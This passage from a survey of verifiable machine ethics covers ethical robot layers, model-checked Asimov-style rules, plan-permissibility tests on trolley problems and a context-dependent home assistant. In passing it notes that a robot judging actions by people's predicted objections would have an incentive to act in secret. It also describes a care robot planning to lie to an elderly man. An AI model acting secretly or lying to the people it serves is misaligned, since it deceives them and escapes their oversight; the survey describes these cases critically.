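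This shows a weakness in the property, because a robot can satisfy it by going somewhere from which it cannot help. The engine did not steer the robot away from the corner because it simulated only one action ahead, and the humans did not appear to be in danger until they had moved. Dennis and colleagues list this short horizon as one of the system's limitations, because the system cannot detect that an action will leave it with only unethical options.

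Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first human never falls into the hole and the second falls with probability 0.71875. So at least one human stays out in every run, and both do in about 28 per cent of runs. With the e-pucks, at least one stayed out in 58 per cent of runs and both did in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, on which the robot could cross the arena in one step. The humans also moved at random in the model but steadily in the arena. Bremner and colleagues later cited the mismatch between model and experiment when they explained how hard it is to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is tightly integrated into a larger program.

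Dennis and colleagues got their more useful result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 for all four. The checker proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. This holds however people move, as long as the predictions are right.

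A second proof showed that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would either do the same or put a human in the hole or in a collision. The robot would therefore destroy itself to avoid bumping lightly into someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for such cases.

### A checker that asks for more options

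The e-puck could simulate every point on its grid because the grid was small. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots and simulated only a limited set of options that the robot's ordinary controller supplied. Dennis and Fisher point out that this controller must have been taking ethics into account implicitly, since it would otherwise have had no reason to suggest a rescue. Bremner and colleagues had the ethical component itself suggest the options.

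The ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. In the experiments, a task is a place to walk to. About once a second, the controller proposes walking to object A or object B, and the simulation module predicts the outcome of each. It assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards whichever object is closest to that line, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. For each task, it reports how close the human and the robot would each come to danger and how far the robot would be from its objective.

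The decision module, a small BDI agent written in Python, reads these numbers. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, it calls the planner module. The planner module marks the earliest point on the human's predicted path where the robot could arrive in time, and two more points at equal distances further along. The simulator tests these three interception points too, and the decision module chooses from all five options. A fourth module, the "ethical black box", records timestamped positions, predictions, beliefs and comparisons so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

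Ethan calls its planner only after its ordinary plans have visibly failed. Bremner and colleagues' robot checks its ordinary options before using them, so it can reject one that would reach its goal but harm someone. It still depends on what its planner module supplies. They say their method for choosing interception points would not generalize well and probably misses the best solutions even in their own arena.

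The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to choose among the options because the laws are simple and well known. They did not claim that the laws are good ethics. The module compares two options first by the human's safety, then by obedience to any human order, and then by the robot's own safety. If two options still tie and the human is far from danger, the module prefers the one that gives the robot the longest wait at the interception point, in case the prediction is slightly wrong. In a tie when the human is close to danger, it prefers the option with the shortest walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

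Distances are almost never exactly equal, so without some tolerance the human's safety would settle every comparison. Each comparison therefore has a threshold, beyond which all values count as good enough. Let d(p) be the human's distance from danger under option p, and θ the threshold. Then p is better than q for the human if

min(d(p), θ) > min(d(q), θ).

With θ at 1.5 metres, an option that keeps the human 2 metres from danger ties with one that keeps them 3 metres away, and the module uses the human's order to choose between them. An option that lets the human come within 1.4 metres of danger ranks below both, whatever the order. The module can therefore account for how serious a risk is, which Ethan's annotations could not express.

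### Five trials

Bremner and colleagues tested the system in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with one NAO robot as the ethical robot and another playing the human. They designated object A as dangerous and object B as safe. The human walked at about 2 centimetres a second and the ethical robot at about 4, which gave the ethical robot time to intercept.

| Trial | Human | Robot's own goal or order | What the robot did |
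|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | Own goal is A | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | Ordered to A | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walks towards A | Own goal is B | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | Walks towards A | Ordered to A | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Rescue with extra rules | Walks towards A | Own goal is B | Waited on the human's path, then went to B |

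In the rescue trial, two of the three interception points kept the human far enough from danger. Both brought the robot inside its own danger threshold, so the robot chose the one further from A. It misjudged the walking times and met the human from the side instead of head-on, but the human still stopped because the robot kept revising its plan.

Only the last of the five trials used the preferences for a long wait and a short walk. This time the robot chose the middle interception point, which was closer to danger but gave it more time to get into position, and it met the human squarely. Bremner and colleagues had also reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. At the old threshold, the comparison of the robot's own safety would have decided the choice before waiting time was considered. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of the added preferences and the lower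 thresholds.

All five trials went as the laws required. Bremner and colleagues report one run of each and describe it as representative, so there is no success rate to compare with the e-pucks' 58 per cent. The robot infers people's destinations only from their movement, so it treats anyone standing still as safe, even someone who stopped only because the robot was in the way.

### What the proofs cost

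Bremner and colleagues then translated the decision module automatically from Python into a form that Agent Java PathFinder could check. They proved three properties, which correspond to Asimov's three laws, for the case in which a human has given an order. Write p ≺h q for "p is better than q for the human's safety", and use ≺o for obedience to the order and ≺r for the robot's safety. Following their explanations, the properties are:

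□ (B current(p) → ¬(q ≺h p))

□ (B current(p) ∧ q ≺o p → p ≺h q)

□ (B current(p) ∧ q ≺r p → p ≺h q ∨ p ≺o q)

The last one, for example, requires that if the robot chooses p even though q would be safer for the robot, then p is better than q for the human or follows the order better.

Two of the three formulas that Bremner and colleagues printed do not match these explanations. The first reverses the two options, so it forbids the robot to choose an option that is safer for the human. The checker would have rejected this, so they presumably ran the correct version. The third swaps the human's safety and the robot's safety. Its condition then describes a case that the first property already excludes, so a checker would report success without checking anything about Asimov's third law. Dennis prints the third formula correctly in a later set of slides, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*. The published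 definition of the threshold comparison is also reversed, although the text beside it is correct. The robots behaved properly, so these are probably mistakes in the write-up, like Ethan's reversed ranks.

With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three options, Bremner and colleagues stopped the checker after a week without a result.

The number of pairs explains most of this. The checker tries every possible result of each comparison instead of calculating distances. Under each of the three laws, the first option in a pair may be better than the second, worse or tied, so one pair has 3³ = 27 combinations of results. Three options form three pairs and have 27³ = 19,683 combinations, before the checker considers walking distance, waiting time and whether the human is close to danger. This rapid growth is called state explosion. Five options,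 the number the robot compared in its rescue trials, form ten pairs and have about 200 trillion combinations.

Many of these combinations are impossible. For example, the checker explores cases in which p is safer for the human than q, q is safer than r, and r is safer than p. No three distances can be related in this way. In these cases no option beats all the others, so the decision module chooses nothing. The checker therefore quickly found a counterexample to another property Bremner and colleagues wanted, which was that the robot eventually chooses some option.

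They then added two assumptions. The first was that the comparison under each law is transitive, so if p ranks above q and q ranks above r, then p ranks above r. For one law and three options, this leaves 19 of the 27 possible sets of results, which reduces the 19,683 combinations to 6,859. Combining the laws can still produce a cycle. Suppose p is safer for the human than r, q ties with both on safety, and obedience favours r over q and q over p. Then p ranks above r, r above q, and q above p. The second assumption excludes such cases by requiring the overall ordering to be transitive and never to rank two options above each other.

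The checker finished with both assumptions in place. The model had 1,708,076 states, and the three proofs took between 64 and 76 hours each. The proof that the robot eventually chooses an option took about three days.

Bremner and colleagues describe a robot that chooses among five options, two from the controller and three added by the planner module, but they argue that three options are enough because the planner module generates three. For the three properties, a short argument by hand extends the check to all five. The module selects an option only if it beats each of the others in a direct comparison. An option that is worse for the human than another cannot beat that other option, so it is never selected, however many options there are. The same reasoning works for orders and for the robot's safety.

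The checker is still useful because the hand argument applies only to the published rules, which the code may not implement correctly. But the checker examined a translation of the code, so a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the robot's code. Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a checker that works directly on Python.

Neither kind of proof covers the thresholds. Suppose someone enters 0.15 metres instead of 1.5 as the threshold for the human's safety. The robots in the trials stopped half a metre from any object, so every option would count as safe for the human, and the ethical layer would never call its planner. The robot would let the human walk up to A. All three properties would still hold, because the checker uses only the results of the comparisons, not the distances themselves.

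### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Assumptions make a proof feasible by removing cases from the model, but the guarantee then holds only if the assumptions do. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) proposed writing the assumptions once, in a formal notation. Software turns them into an environment for the model checker before deployment and a monitor that compares them with real events afterwards.

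*Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of a cruise control that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, all 16 combinations are possible at any moment. Proving that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking took 949 states and nearly 19 minutes. Assuming that drivers never press both pedals at once, and that they accelerate only when it is safe, leaves ten combinations and reduced the proof to 355 states and less than five minutes. A later keynote paper by Dennis, with the same title, reports a similar reduction, from 4,906 states to 1,677.

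Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions. The property no longer held in general, because a driver could keep accelerating and the car would never brake. But it still held under the assumptions, so the checker approved the program. In a motorway simulation, accelerating in unsafe conditions could crash the car, and the monitor reported the broken assumption the moment the driver accelerated.

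The warning may come too late for that driver, so monitoring is probably most valuable during testing, when engineers can still correct the assumption and repeat the proof. Dennis suggests that in a deployed system the monitor's alarm could trigger a handover to a human or a fail-safe mode, though neither would help much if the car is about to crash.

Bremner and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring for their own assumptions, but it would catch little there. Once the program cuts every distance off at its threshold, it compares ordinary numbers, and "greater than" is always transitive for numbers. They also prove this informally. The doubtful assumptions are those in the simulator, such as that people walk in straight lines towards objects. The proofs do not cover these assumptions, but the rescue depends on them. A monitor could compare each predicted position with the tracked position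 a second later and raise an alarm when the two repeatedly differ. This would also measure how often the robot's annotations are wrong.

### One arbiter with several sources of evidence

A movement simulator can produce evidence only about movement, so Dennis and Fisher's ethical arbiter would draw on several components, which they call evidential reasoners. A safety reasoner might run a simulation, while a privacy reasoner might apply rules about who may receive which information. Each reasoner expresses its findings about the available options as logical statements or numbers, and the arbiter compares these findings and returns a decision.

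The arbiter would be declarative, meaning its program states the rules for a good choice instead of the steps for finding one. Dennis and Fisher want this because people can read such rules and model checkers can verify them. They leave open whether the arbiter or the reasoners may request new plans, and they say the architecture solves none of the practical problems they identify.

*Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) turns the proposal into reusable programs: evidential reasoners, an arbiter and an agent that carries out the chosen action. It applies them to two cases. The arbiter adds up utilities in one and follows rules about what is permitted or forbidden in the other. In this version each reasoner recommends a single action instead of assessing every option, which simplifies the arbiter but can lose good compromises. If the safety reasoner recommends one action and the autonomy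 reasoner another, the arbiter does not receive a third action that both would have ranked a close second.

Even a simulator that predicted every movement perfectly would miss some concerns, because they depend on what the person knows and wants. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that the human does not know which objects are dangerous. Suppose the person walking towards the hole is an engineer who has come to repair it. The engineer's path may be the same as that of someone who hasn't noticed the hole, so the simulator predicts the same danger and the robot blocks the way, interfering with the engineer instead of rescuing someone.

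The same is true of consent, promises and much of privacy. Whether a robot may tell a daughter that her father has missed his medication depends on what he has agreed to, which the robot cannot determine by predicting where the message will go. A good enough model of the father might predict whether he would object, but people do not object to what they never find out about. A robot that chose its actions by predicted objections would therefore have an incentive to act in secret.

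To address concerns about free will, Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot may have to find out what people want, and how strongly, before it decides whether to intervene. Often it could ask. There is usually time for a conversation about medication, but not when someone is a few steps from a hole. In that case the robot has to act on a default assumption about what the person knows and wants. In Bremner and colleagues' design, that assumption is in the simulator, which is outside the part they verified.

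## Judging a whole plan by different ethical theories

Ethan and the Bristol robots compare options by the harm they may lead to. Many ethical theories also consider how the harm comes about. They may treat killing someone as worse than letting someone die, or using a death to reach a goal as worse than causing one as a side effect. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns six ethical principles into formal tests for a finished plan. A longer version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. The tests need only the plan and a model of the situation, so they work the same way on plans from a heuristic search, a neural network or a person.

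### Facts, actions and moral values

In the model, a state of the world is a list of facts, such as "the lever points right". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change some of the facts. The model can also contain events that happen at fixed times without the agent doing anything.

The modeller gives every fact and every action a moral value: negative for bad, zero for neutral, positive for good. The value of a state s is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it:

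u(s) = Σ u(f), over all facts f that hold in s.

The modeller sets an action's value independently of its effects, because some theories regard certain actions as wrong in themselves. For example, the modeller can mark lying as bad even when nothing bad follows from the lie.

Lindner and colleagues apply their tests to the trolley problem, a pair of thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Pulling the lever has a moral value of 0. The trolley's advance is an outside event. At time 1 the trolley enters whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The one person's survival is worth 1 and their death −1, while the five people's survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5. The goal is for the five to survive. Pulling the lever leads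 to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. The final states are again worth 4 and −4, but the modellers gave the push itself a value of −1.

### The six tests

| Principle | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself |
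| Utilitarian | No state the agent could have reached has a higher value than the plan's final state |
| Do no harm | Every bad fact in the final state would still hold if the agent had skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination |
| Asimovian | Every bad fact in the final state is one that no other plan could have avoided |
| Do no instrumental harm | No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal |
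| Double effect | It passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a value above zero |

The do-no-harm test checks what happens when combinations of actions are skipped, because several actions may cause the same harm. Suppose a robot opens two taps, either of which would flood the room. The room still floods if the robot skips only one, so only the variant without both shows that the plan caused the flood. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too and continues.

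To find out whether a harm is a means to the goal, the program keeps all the actions but deletes the harm from the effects of some of them. If the plan then fails to reach the goal, the harm was a means. Here too the program has to try different combinations of deletions. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Light is a means to that goal, but deleting it from only one of the two actions leaves the object visible.

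Any plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, since the shortened versions of a plan are among its alternatives. However, a plan can pass the do-no-harm test and fail the do-no-instrumental-harm test. This happens when the plan makes use of a harm that would have happened anyway, because the do-no-harm test permits unavoidable harm.

### Verdicts on the switch and the footbridge

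| Principle | Pull the lever | Leave the lever | Push the man | Leave the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Utilitarian | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Do no harm | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Asimovian | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Do no instrumental harm | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Double effect | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Lindner and colleagues discuss most of these verdicts, and the rest follow from their definitions. The do-no-instrumental-harm test separates the two cases. If the person on the side track survived, the five would still be safe, so that person's death is a side effect. In the footbridge model, deleting the man's death from the effects of the push leaves him on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means to saving them.

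No option passes the Asimovian test in either case, because whatever the bystander does, someone dies whom another choice would have saved. A plan checker that used this test as a veto would reject every plan, including doing nothing. Bremner and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because it uses Asimov's laws to rank its options.

The double-effect test also rejects both options on the footbridge, although people who accept the principle usually conclude that the bystander should leave the man alone. Doing nothing fails because it leads to a state worth −4. It also isn't a plan in this model, since it doesn't reach the goal. An engineer using the test would have to decide separately what the system does when no plan passes.

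### Why single actions are not enough

In the trolley problem, the bystander harms nobody immediately by pulling the lever. The trolley kills someone two time steps later, so checking only the action's immediate effects would miss the death. Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A cleaning robot can safely pour either bleach or an acidic cleaner into a bucket, but pouring in both produces chlorine gas.

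Judging actions one at a time can also rule out good plans. Lindner and colleagues point out that a utilitarian who judged each action separately could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain. For example, a care robot could not take away someone's wheelchair for five minutes to repair the brakes.

Only the deontological test judges each action separately. The other tests judge harm by the final state, so they overlook any harm that the plan later undoes. For example, a plan in which a robot hurts someone and then treats the injury may pass. If this is unacceptable, the modeller can add a fact such as "someone was hurt", which becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

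### How long the tests take

For the deontological test, a program reads each action's value once, so its running time is proportional to the plan's length.

The do-no-harm test is much harder. Each action can stay in the plan or drop out, so a ten-action plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 variants, counting the original. A program that tried a million variants a second would need about a second for a plan of 20 actions, 18 minutes for 30 and nearly 13 days for 40. Better algorithms can often avoid trying every variant, but Lindner and colleagues proved that the test is co-NP-complete. One variant that avoids the harm is enough to show that a plan fails, but no known method can always confirm a pass without the running time growing exponentially in the worst case. The do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests are also co-NP-complete.

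The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, and are probably even harder. To approve a plan, the checker must show that no other plan, however long, reaches a better state (for the utilitarian test) or avoids the harm (for the Asimovian test). This undermines the main reason for using a separate checker, that checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. A utilitarian checker has to search as thoroughly as a planner, and a mistake in its search could make it approve a bad plan. The utilitarian standard is also very demanding, since a robot that correctly fetches a glass of water fails if it could also have fed a hungry cat.

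These results describe the worst case. In *Moral Planning*, a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) measured the do-no-harm test on four puzzles based on Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player steps or pushes a crate onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes.

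In the third puzzle, the shortest solution takes five moves and kills the cat, while the shortest harmless one that Benninger's planner found takes 22. An ordinary A\* search found the five-move solution in at most 0.003 seconds. A version that applied the do-no-harm test to each finished plan, and kept searching until one passed, took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the heuristic. The fourth puzzle is the same except for a train crash at the start that the player cannot prevent. The version with the test took 809 to 851 seconds on that puzzle.

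The unavoidable crash slows the program so much because of the order of its checks. If the final state contains nothing bad, the plan passes immediately. If the plan killed the cat, the program detects this almost at once because it first tests the variant that skips every action. But when a good plan ends with a harm the player could not prevent, the program has to test all 4,194,304 variants of the 22 moves to establish that none avoids it.

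This is a problem for checking plans in real time, because there is nearly always some harm that a robot cannot prevent. A modeller can leave such harms out of the model, but must be sure that the robot cannot affect them. Engineers can also keep plans short, or set a time limit and reject any plan whose check has not finished. A time limit is safe only if the robot has something acceptable to do in the meantime. It would also reject good plans more often than bad ones, because bad plans usually fail the check quickly.

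### What depends on the modeller

Even when a plan checker applies these tests correctly, its verdict can depend on an arbitrary choice in the model. In Lindner and colleagues' footbridge model, the man's death is a direct effect of the push and happens before the trolley arrives. In a more realistic model, the push might put him on the track and the trolley then kill him, which would make his death an effect of an outside event. The do-no-instrumental-harm test deletes harms only from the effects of the plan's own actions, so it would have nothing to delete and the push would pass.

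Extending the deletion to outside events would not fix this. The bystander needs the man's body on the track, and in the new model his body would stop the trolley even if the man survived. One can often redescribe a case this way, so that the agent needs only something very close to the harm, not the harm itself. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. The push would still fail the double-effect test, but only because the modeller gave that action a value of −1.

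Benninger found a similar problem in Sokoban. In one position, a crate is on the track. The player plans to move right twice and push a different crate upwards, and the train then crashes into the crate on the track. If the player skipped the first move, the same push would clear the track. But the planner stores each move with its exact squares, so "move right from square 2 to square 3" becomes impossible if the player is still on square 1. The program skips that move too, never finds the variant that prevents the crash, and passes the plan. When Benninger rewrote the action as "move right", the planner rejected this plan and found another, but preparing the puzzle for the search took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07.

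Benninger considers the stricter verdict correct, but this is debatable. The crash would also have happened if the player had done nothing, so in ordinary language the plan failed to prevent the harm but did not cause it. The formal test rejects the plan only because a shortened version of it happens to perform a rescue, which has little to do with whether the plan does harm.

The double-effect test also depends on how the modeller assigns moral values, because it requires the final state to have a value above zero. If deaths have negative values but survival has a value of zero, pulling the lever leads to a state worth −1 and fails the test. The utilitarian verdict stays the same, because pulling the lever is still better than doing nothing.

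Adding irrelevant facts can also change the result. Suppose the bystander pulls the lever to save one person, and the trolley kills five others as a side effect. The final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan fails. If the modeller includes ten spectators who are safe throughout, each worth 1, the same plan leads to a state worth 6 and passes. Comparing the plan's final state with the final state after doing nothing would solve this problem, because the spectators would add the same amount to both.

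Sensible-looking numbers can have odd consequences when a program adds them up. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of valuing an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as a death.

Kolker and colleagues also point out that Lindner and colleagues' tests assume that the outcome of every action is certain. In an example from the machine ethics literature, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If Hal waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60 per cent chance that both survive, a 30 per cent chance that exactly one of them dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. But a theory that forbids any chance of breaking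 the law rules out stealing, whatever its expected value.

Their planner evaluates a decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against the decision if it violates a moral theory that an outcome of some alternative would have respected, and the decision made such a violation more likely than the alternative did. The planner chooses the course of action least likely to end in this kind of justified regret. People with a stake in the system choose the theories and may rank them. The method therefore handles uncertainty and moral disagreement, but someone has to supply probabilities as well as values.

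### Ranked values

In 2023, Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, avoided numerical weights by ranking the values, as Ethan's designers had done. They wrote each value as a temporal-logic formula, so it can apply to the whole course of a plan. Their example is a childcare robot that hands out toys to two children, Adam and Beth. It has three values, in order of importance:

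1. Each child ends up with at least one toy.
2. Nobody ever takes a toy from someone else.
3. The children end up with the same number of toys.

The rule against taking toys has the form □ ¬take, and equality has the form ◇□ equal, so the shares must eventually become equal and stay equal. With two toys, the robot satisfies all the requirements by giving one to each child. With only one toy, it cannot satisfy them all, and under this ranking it gives the toy to one child. If equality ranked first, the robot would keep the toy.

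When the outcome of each plan is certain, a program can compare two plans by these values in polynomial time, which usually means quickly. Checking that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Picking the best of a given set of plans, as Ethan does, is therefore much easier than proving that a plan is the best possible.

The comparison also becomes PSPACE-complete when other agents may do anything and the robot controls only its own actions. Judging plans by their best or worst outcomes may then fail to distinguish them. If several agents share an office with a full bin, the best outcome of every plan is that somebody empties it, so a robot that judges plans by their best outcomes has no reason to empty it itself. In the toy example, the children could always block the robot and take each other's toys, so all its plans have the same worst outcome.

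Grandi and colleagues therefore suggest considering blame. A robot is passively blameworthy for a violation it could have prevented, given what the other agents did. It is actively blameworthy if its own plan makes an avoidable violation certain. The robot avoids passive blame by emptying the bin. This is a sensible addition, but determining blame is also PSPACE-complete, and the model still assumes that all agents share the same values, know everything relevant and can be certain of the results of their actions.

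### Explaining a verdict by comparison

Telling a user only that a plan is "impermissible" gives them little idea of what to change. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets the user propose an alternative and then explains the ethical difference. In an example using the characters of the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot wants Frank, an elderly man, to exercise, and plans to lie to him by saying that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy. A human moderator asks for a plan in which the robot begs Frank instead. The system produces one and explains that the original plan fails the deontological test because lying is bad, while the new plan passes because begging is not.

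Many plans fail for more than one reason. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two of a plan's three actions are bad. Either one is enough to make the plan fail, but a user who heard about only one might remove it and expect the plan to pass. The program therefore also works out the full set of facts the user would have to change.

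In a dialogue with the 2022 system, a railway conductor asks why it left the lever alone. The system searches for a plan that pulls the lever and satisfies the do-no-harm principle. No such plan exists, so it drops the principle, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and explains that this plan would cause the one person's death. The conductor can then ask the same question under utilitarianism, be told that pulling the lever is permissible, and pull it.

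Switching between theories helps people explore what each one implies, but it also lets them try one principle after another until they get the answer they want. The final explanation in the dialogue makes this easier because it compares leaving the lever, judged by do-no-harm, with pulling it, judged by utilitarianism. It omits that leaving the lever is impermissible under utilitarianism because five people die.

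Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's ethics. They analysed answers from 245 participants, each of whom read the robot's verdict on the switch case with an explanation based on one of three principles. The participants then predicted the robot's verdict on the footbridge case. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man than those who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation. Adding the alternative to the explanation made no statistically significant difference.

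So people could apply a principle from one case to another, but the task was fairly easy. The utilitarian explanation was that "five saved lives is better than one saved life", which almost answers the footbridge question. The experiment also did not include a group that received no explanation, and the researchers doubt that the result would automatically extend to more complicated principles such as double effect.

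### Building the ethics into the planner

Engineers can make the planner look for ethical plans instead of testing finished ones. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes using its formal version of the doctrine both to build compliant systems from scratch and to add a layer that verifies existing systems.

Krarup and colleagues' 2022 system finds its alternative plans by rewriting the planning problem. For the deontological principle, it deletes every bad action from the model. For utilitarianism, it tries the possible final states from best to worst until the planner can reach one. For do-no-harm, it marks each bad fact that the plan's own actions produce, and requires that no marked fact is still true at the end.

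This do-no-harm rule is simpler than the 2019 test. An action causes a harm only if the harm is one of its direct effects, so there are no variants to search. But the planning language no longer includes outside events. The check is fast because the modeller has already worked out who causes what, and has to write the death on the side track as a direct effect of pulling the lever.

Applying an ethical test during the search can take longer than applying it only to finished plans. On Benninger's hardest puzzle, every version that applied the full do-no-harm test to unfinished plans ran out of time after an hour. Testing only finished plans took about 14 minutes. A version that used a simple count of bad facts to guide the search, and applied the full test at the end, took 12 to 13 minutes.

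Someone still has to write the rules, and *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model drafts them and a person corrects them. The user uploads a planning problem in PDDL, the standard language for such problems, and names general principles such as beneficence or privacy. The language model then proposes rules for that situation and explains each one. A principle's implications may depend on the details of the situation. For example, an unauthorised shortcut may be justified when a car's passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip.

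The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The language model then translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical rules, and the user reviews the code. A conversion program turns the rules into action costs, and Fast Downward, a conventional planner, searches for a plan. The last page shows this plan next to the one the planner produces without the rules.

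Action costs make the rules soft constraints, so the ratings from 1 to 5 matter as much as the rules. The side-by-side display is useful because a user may notice from an odd plan that a rating is wrong, even if it looked reasonable.

The translation is the weakest step. In an earlier evaluation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model from early 2025, code generation succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but code that runs may still express the wrong rule. The user is supposed to catch such errors, but Zhong and colleagues recognise that the intended users, such as experts in elderly care, are unlikely to know PDDL.

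Building ethical constraints into the planning problem works only if the planner follows them. A correct search planner cannot use an action deleted from its model, but a language model given the same problem might. Engineers would therefore still need to check the finished plan from an opaque planner. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions takes almost no time, and the same list can also guide the planner.

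## A home assistant whose ethical rules change with context

Ethan has a fixed ethical policy for each phase of flight, and its designers assume that the aircraft is in only one phase at a time. In a home, several contexts can apply at once, such as night, noisy children and a kitchen fire. The rules can also change over time, for example when parents change their minds about screen time. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, an agent built for a simulated home of this kind. Juno can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. Before Juno acts, an ethical reasoner called HERA determines which of these actions are permissible under the values that apply at that moment.

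### Values behind a guard

Juno has a default ethical model, which contains the system's goals, background facts, numerical values for outcomes and a record of which outcomes help or harm whom. Each context has a guard, which is a logical formula such as "it is night and people are awake", and an update, which lists what changes in the model when the guard is true.

In one worked example, people's safety is worth 50, being able to see is worth 10 and using electricity is worth −1. The day context adds the fact that people can see without the lights. The night context reduces the value of seeing to 0. The utilitarian version of HERA adds up the values of each action's consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. In a safe house, the totals are:

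| Context | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Dark evening (default values) | 50 | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 |
| Day | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 |
| Night | 50 | 50 + 0 − 1 = 49 |

So Juno turns on the lights only in the evening, although nobody has written a rule about when to do so.

In every cycle, Juno reads its sensors, resets to the default model and applies the update of each context whose guard is true. It has to reset because updates can add facts and goals but cannot remove them. Otherwise, a fact added during the day, such as people being able to see, would still be in the model at midnight.

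When several guards are true, Juno applies their updates one after another. To stop the order from mattering, Dennis and colleagues require that if two guards can be true together, their updates never give the same outcome different values. This requirement makes the guards more work to write. In the case study, leaving the house normally has a small negative value, which the fire context raises to zero. If the family adds a quarantine context that makes leaving very bad, they have to write its guard as "quarantine and no fire", because a house can catch fire during a quarantine and the two updates would then give leaving different values.

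The contexts work with other ethical theories too. A Kantian version of HERA forbids using people merely as a means, so anyone whom an action affects on the way to its goal must also benefit from the goal. If the children are noisy while a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian Juno turns on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian Juno does not, because the children gain nothing from the parent watching television. It does turn on the console if the parent is wrapping Christmas presents, since the children benefit from those. The children's enjoyment of the console doesn't count in either case because it isn't the goal.

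### A proof about fires

Dennis and colleagues expect users to edit these values. A family can find out by trial and error whether it likes its new screen-time settings, but it can't do that with fires, and the law may also limit what a family can choose. They therefore ran Juno in Agent Java PathFinder, the model checker used for Ethan, and let every guard become true or false at any step. The checker covered every combination of contexts and every order in which they could follow one another. The property was

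□ (B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

where D means that the agent attempts the action. Whenever Juno believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The checker proved this for both the utilitarian and the Kantian version.

The Kantian result depends partly on utilitarian values. The Kantian test only rules out actions, so on an ordinary evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking them. Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the remaining actions. The proof shows that, in a fire, the Kantian test never rules out evacuation and the utilitarian values then favour it.

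A check like this is most useful after someone edits the values. Suppose a parent raises the value of quiet children during television to 60 and leaves safety at 50. If a fire starts while the children are noisy, the console now scores higher than an evacuation. The checker would return a run in which the children stay noisy and Juno never evacuates, and the parent could see which edit caused the problem.

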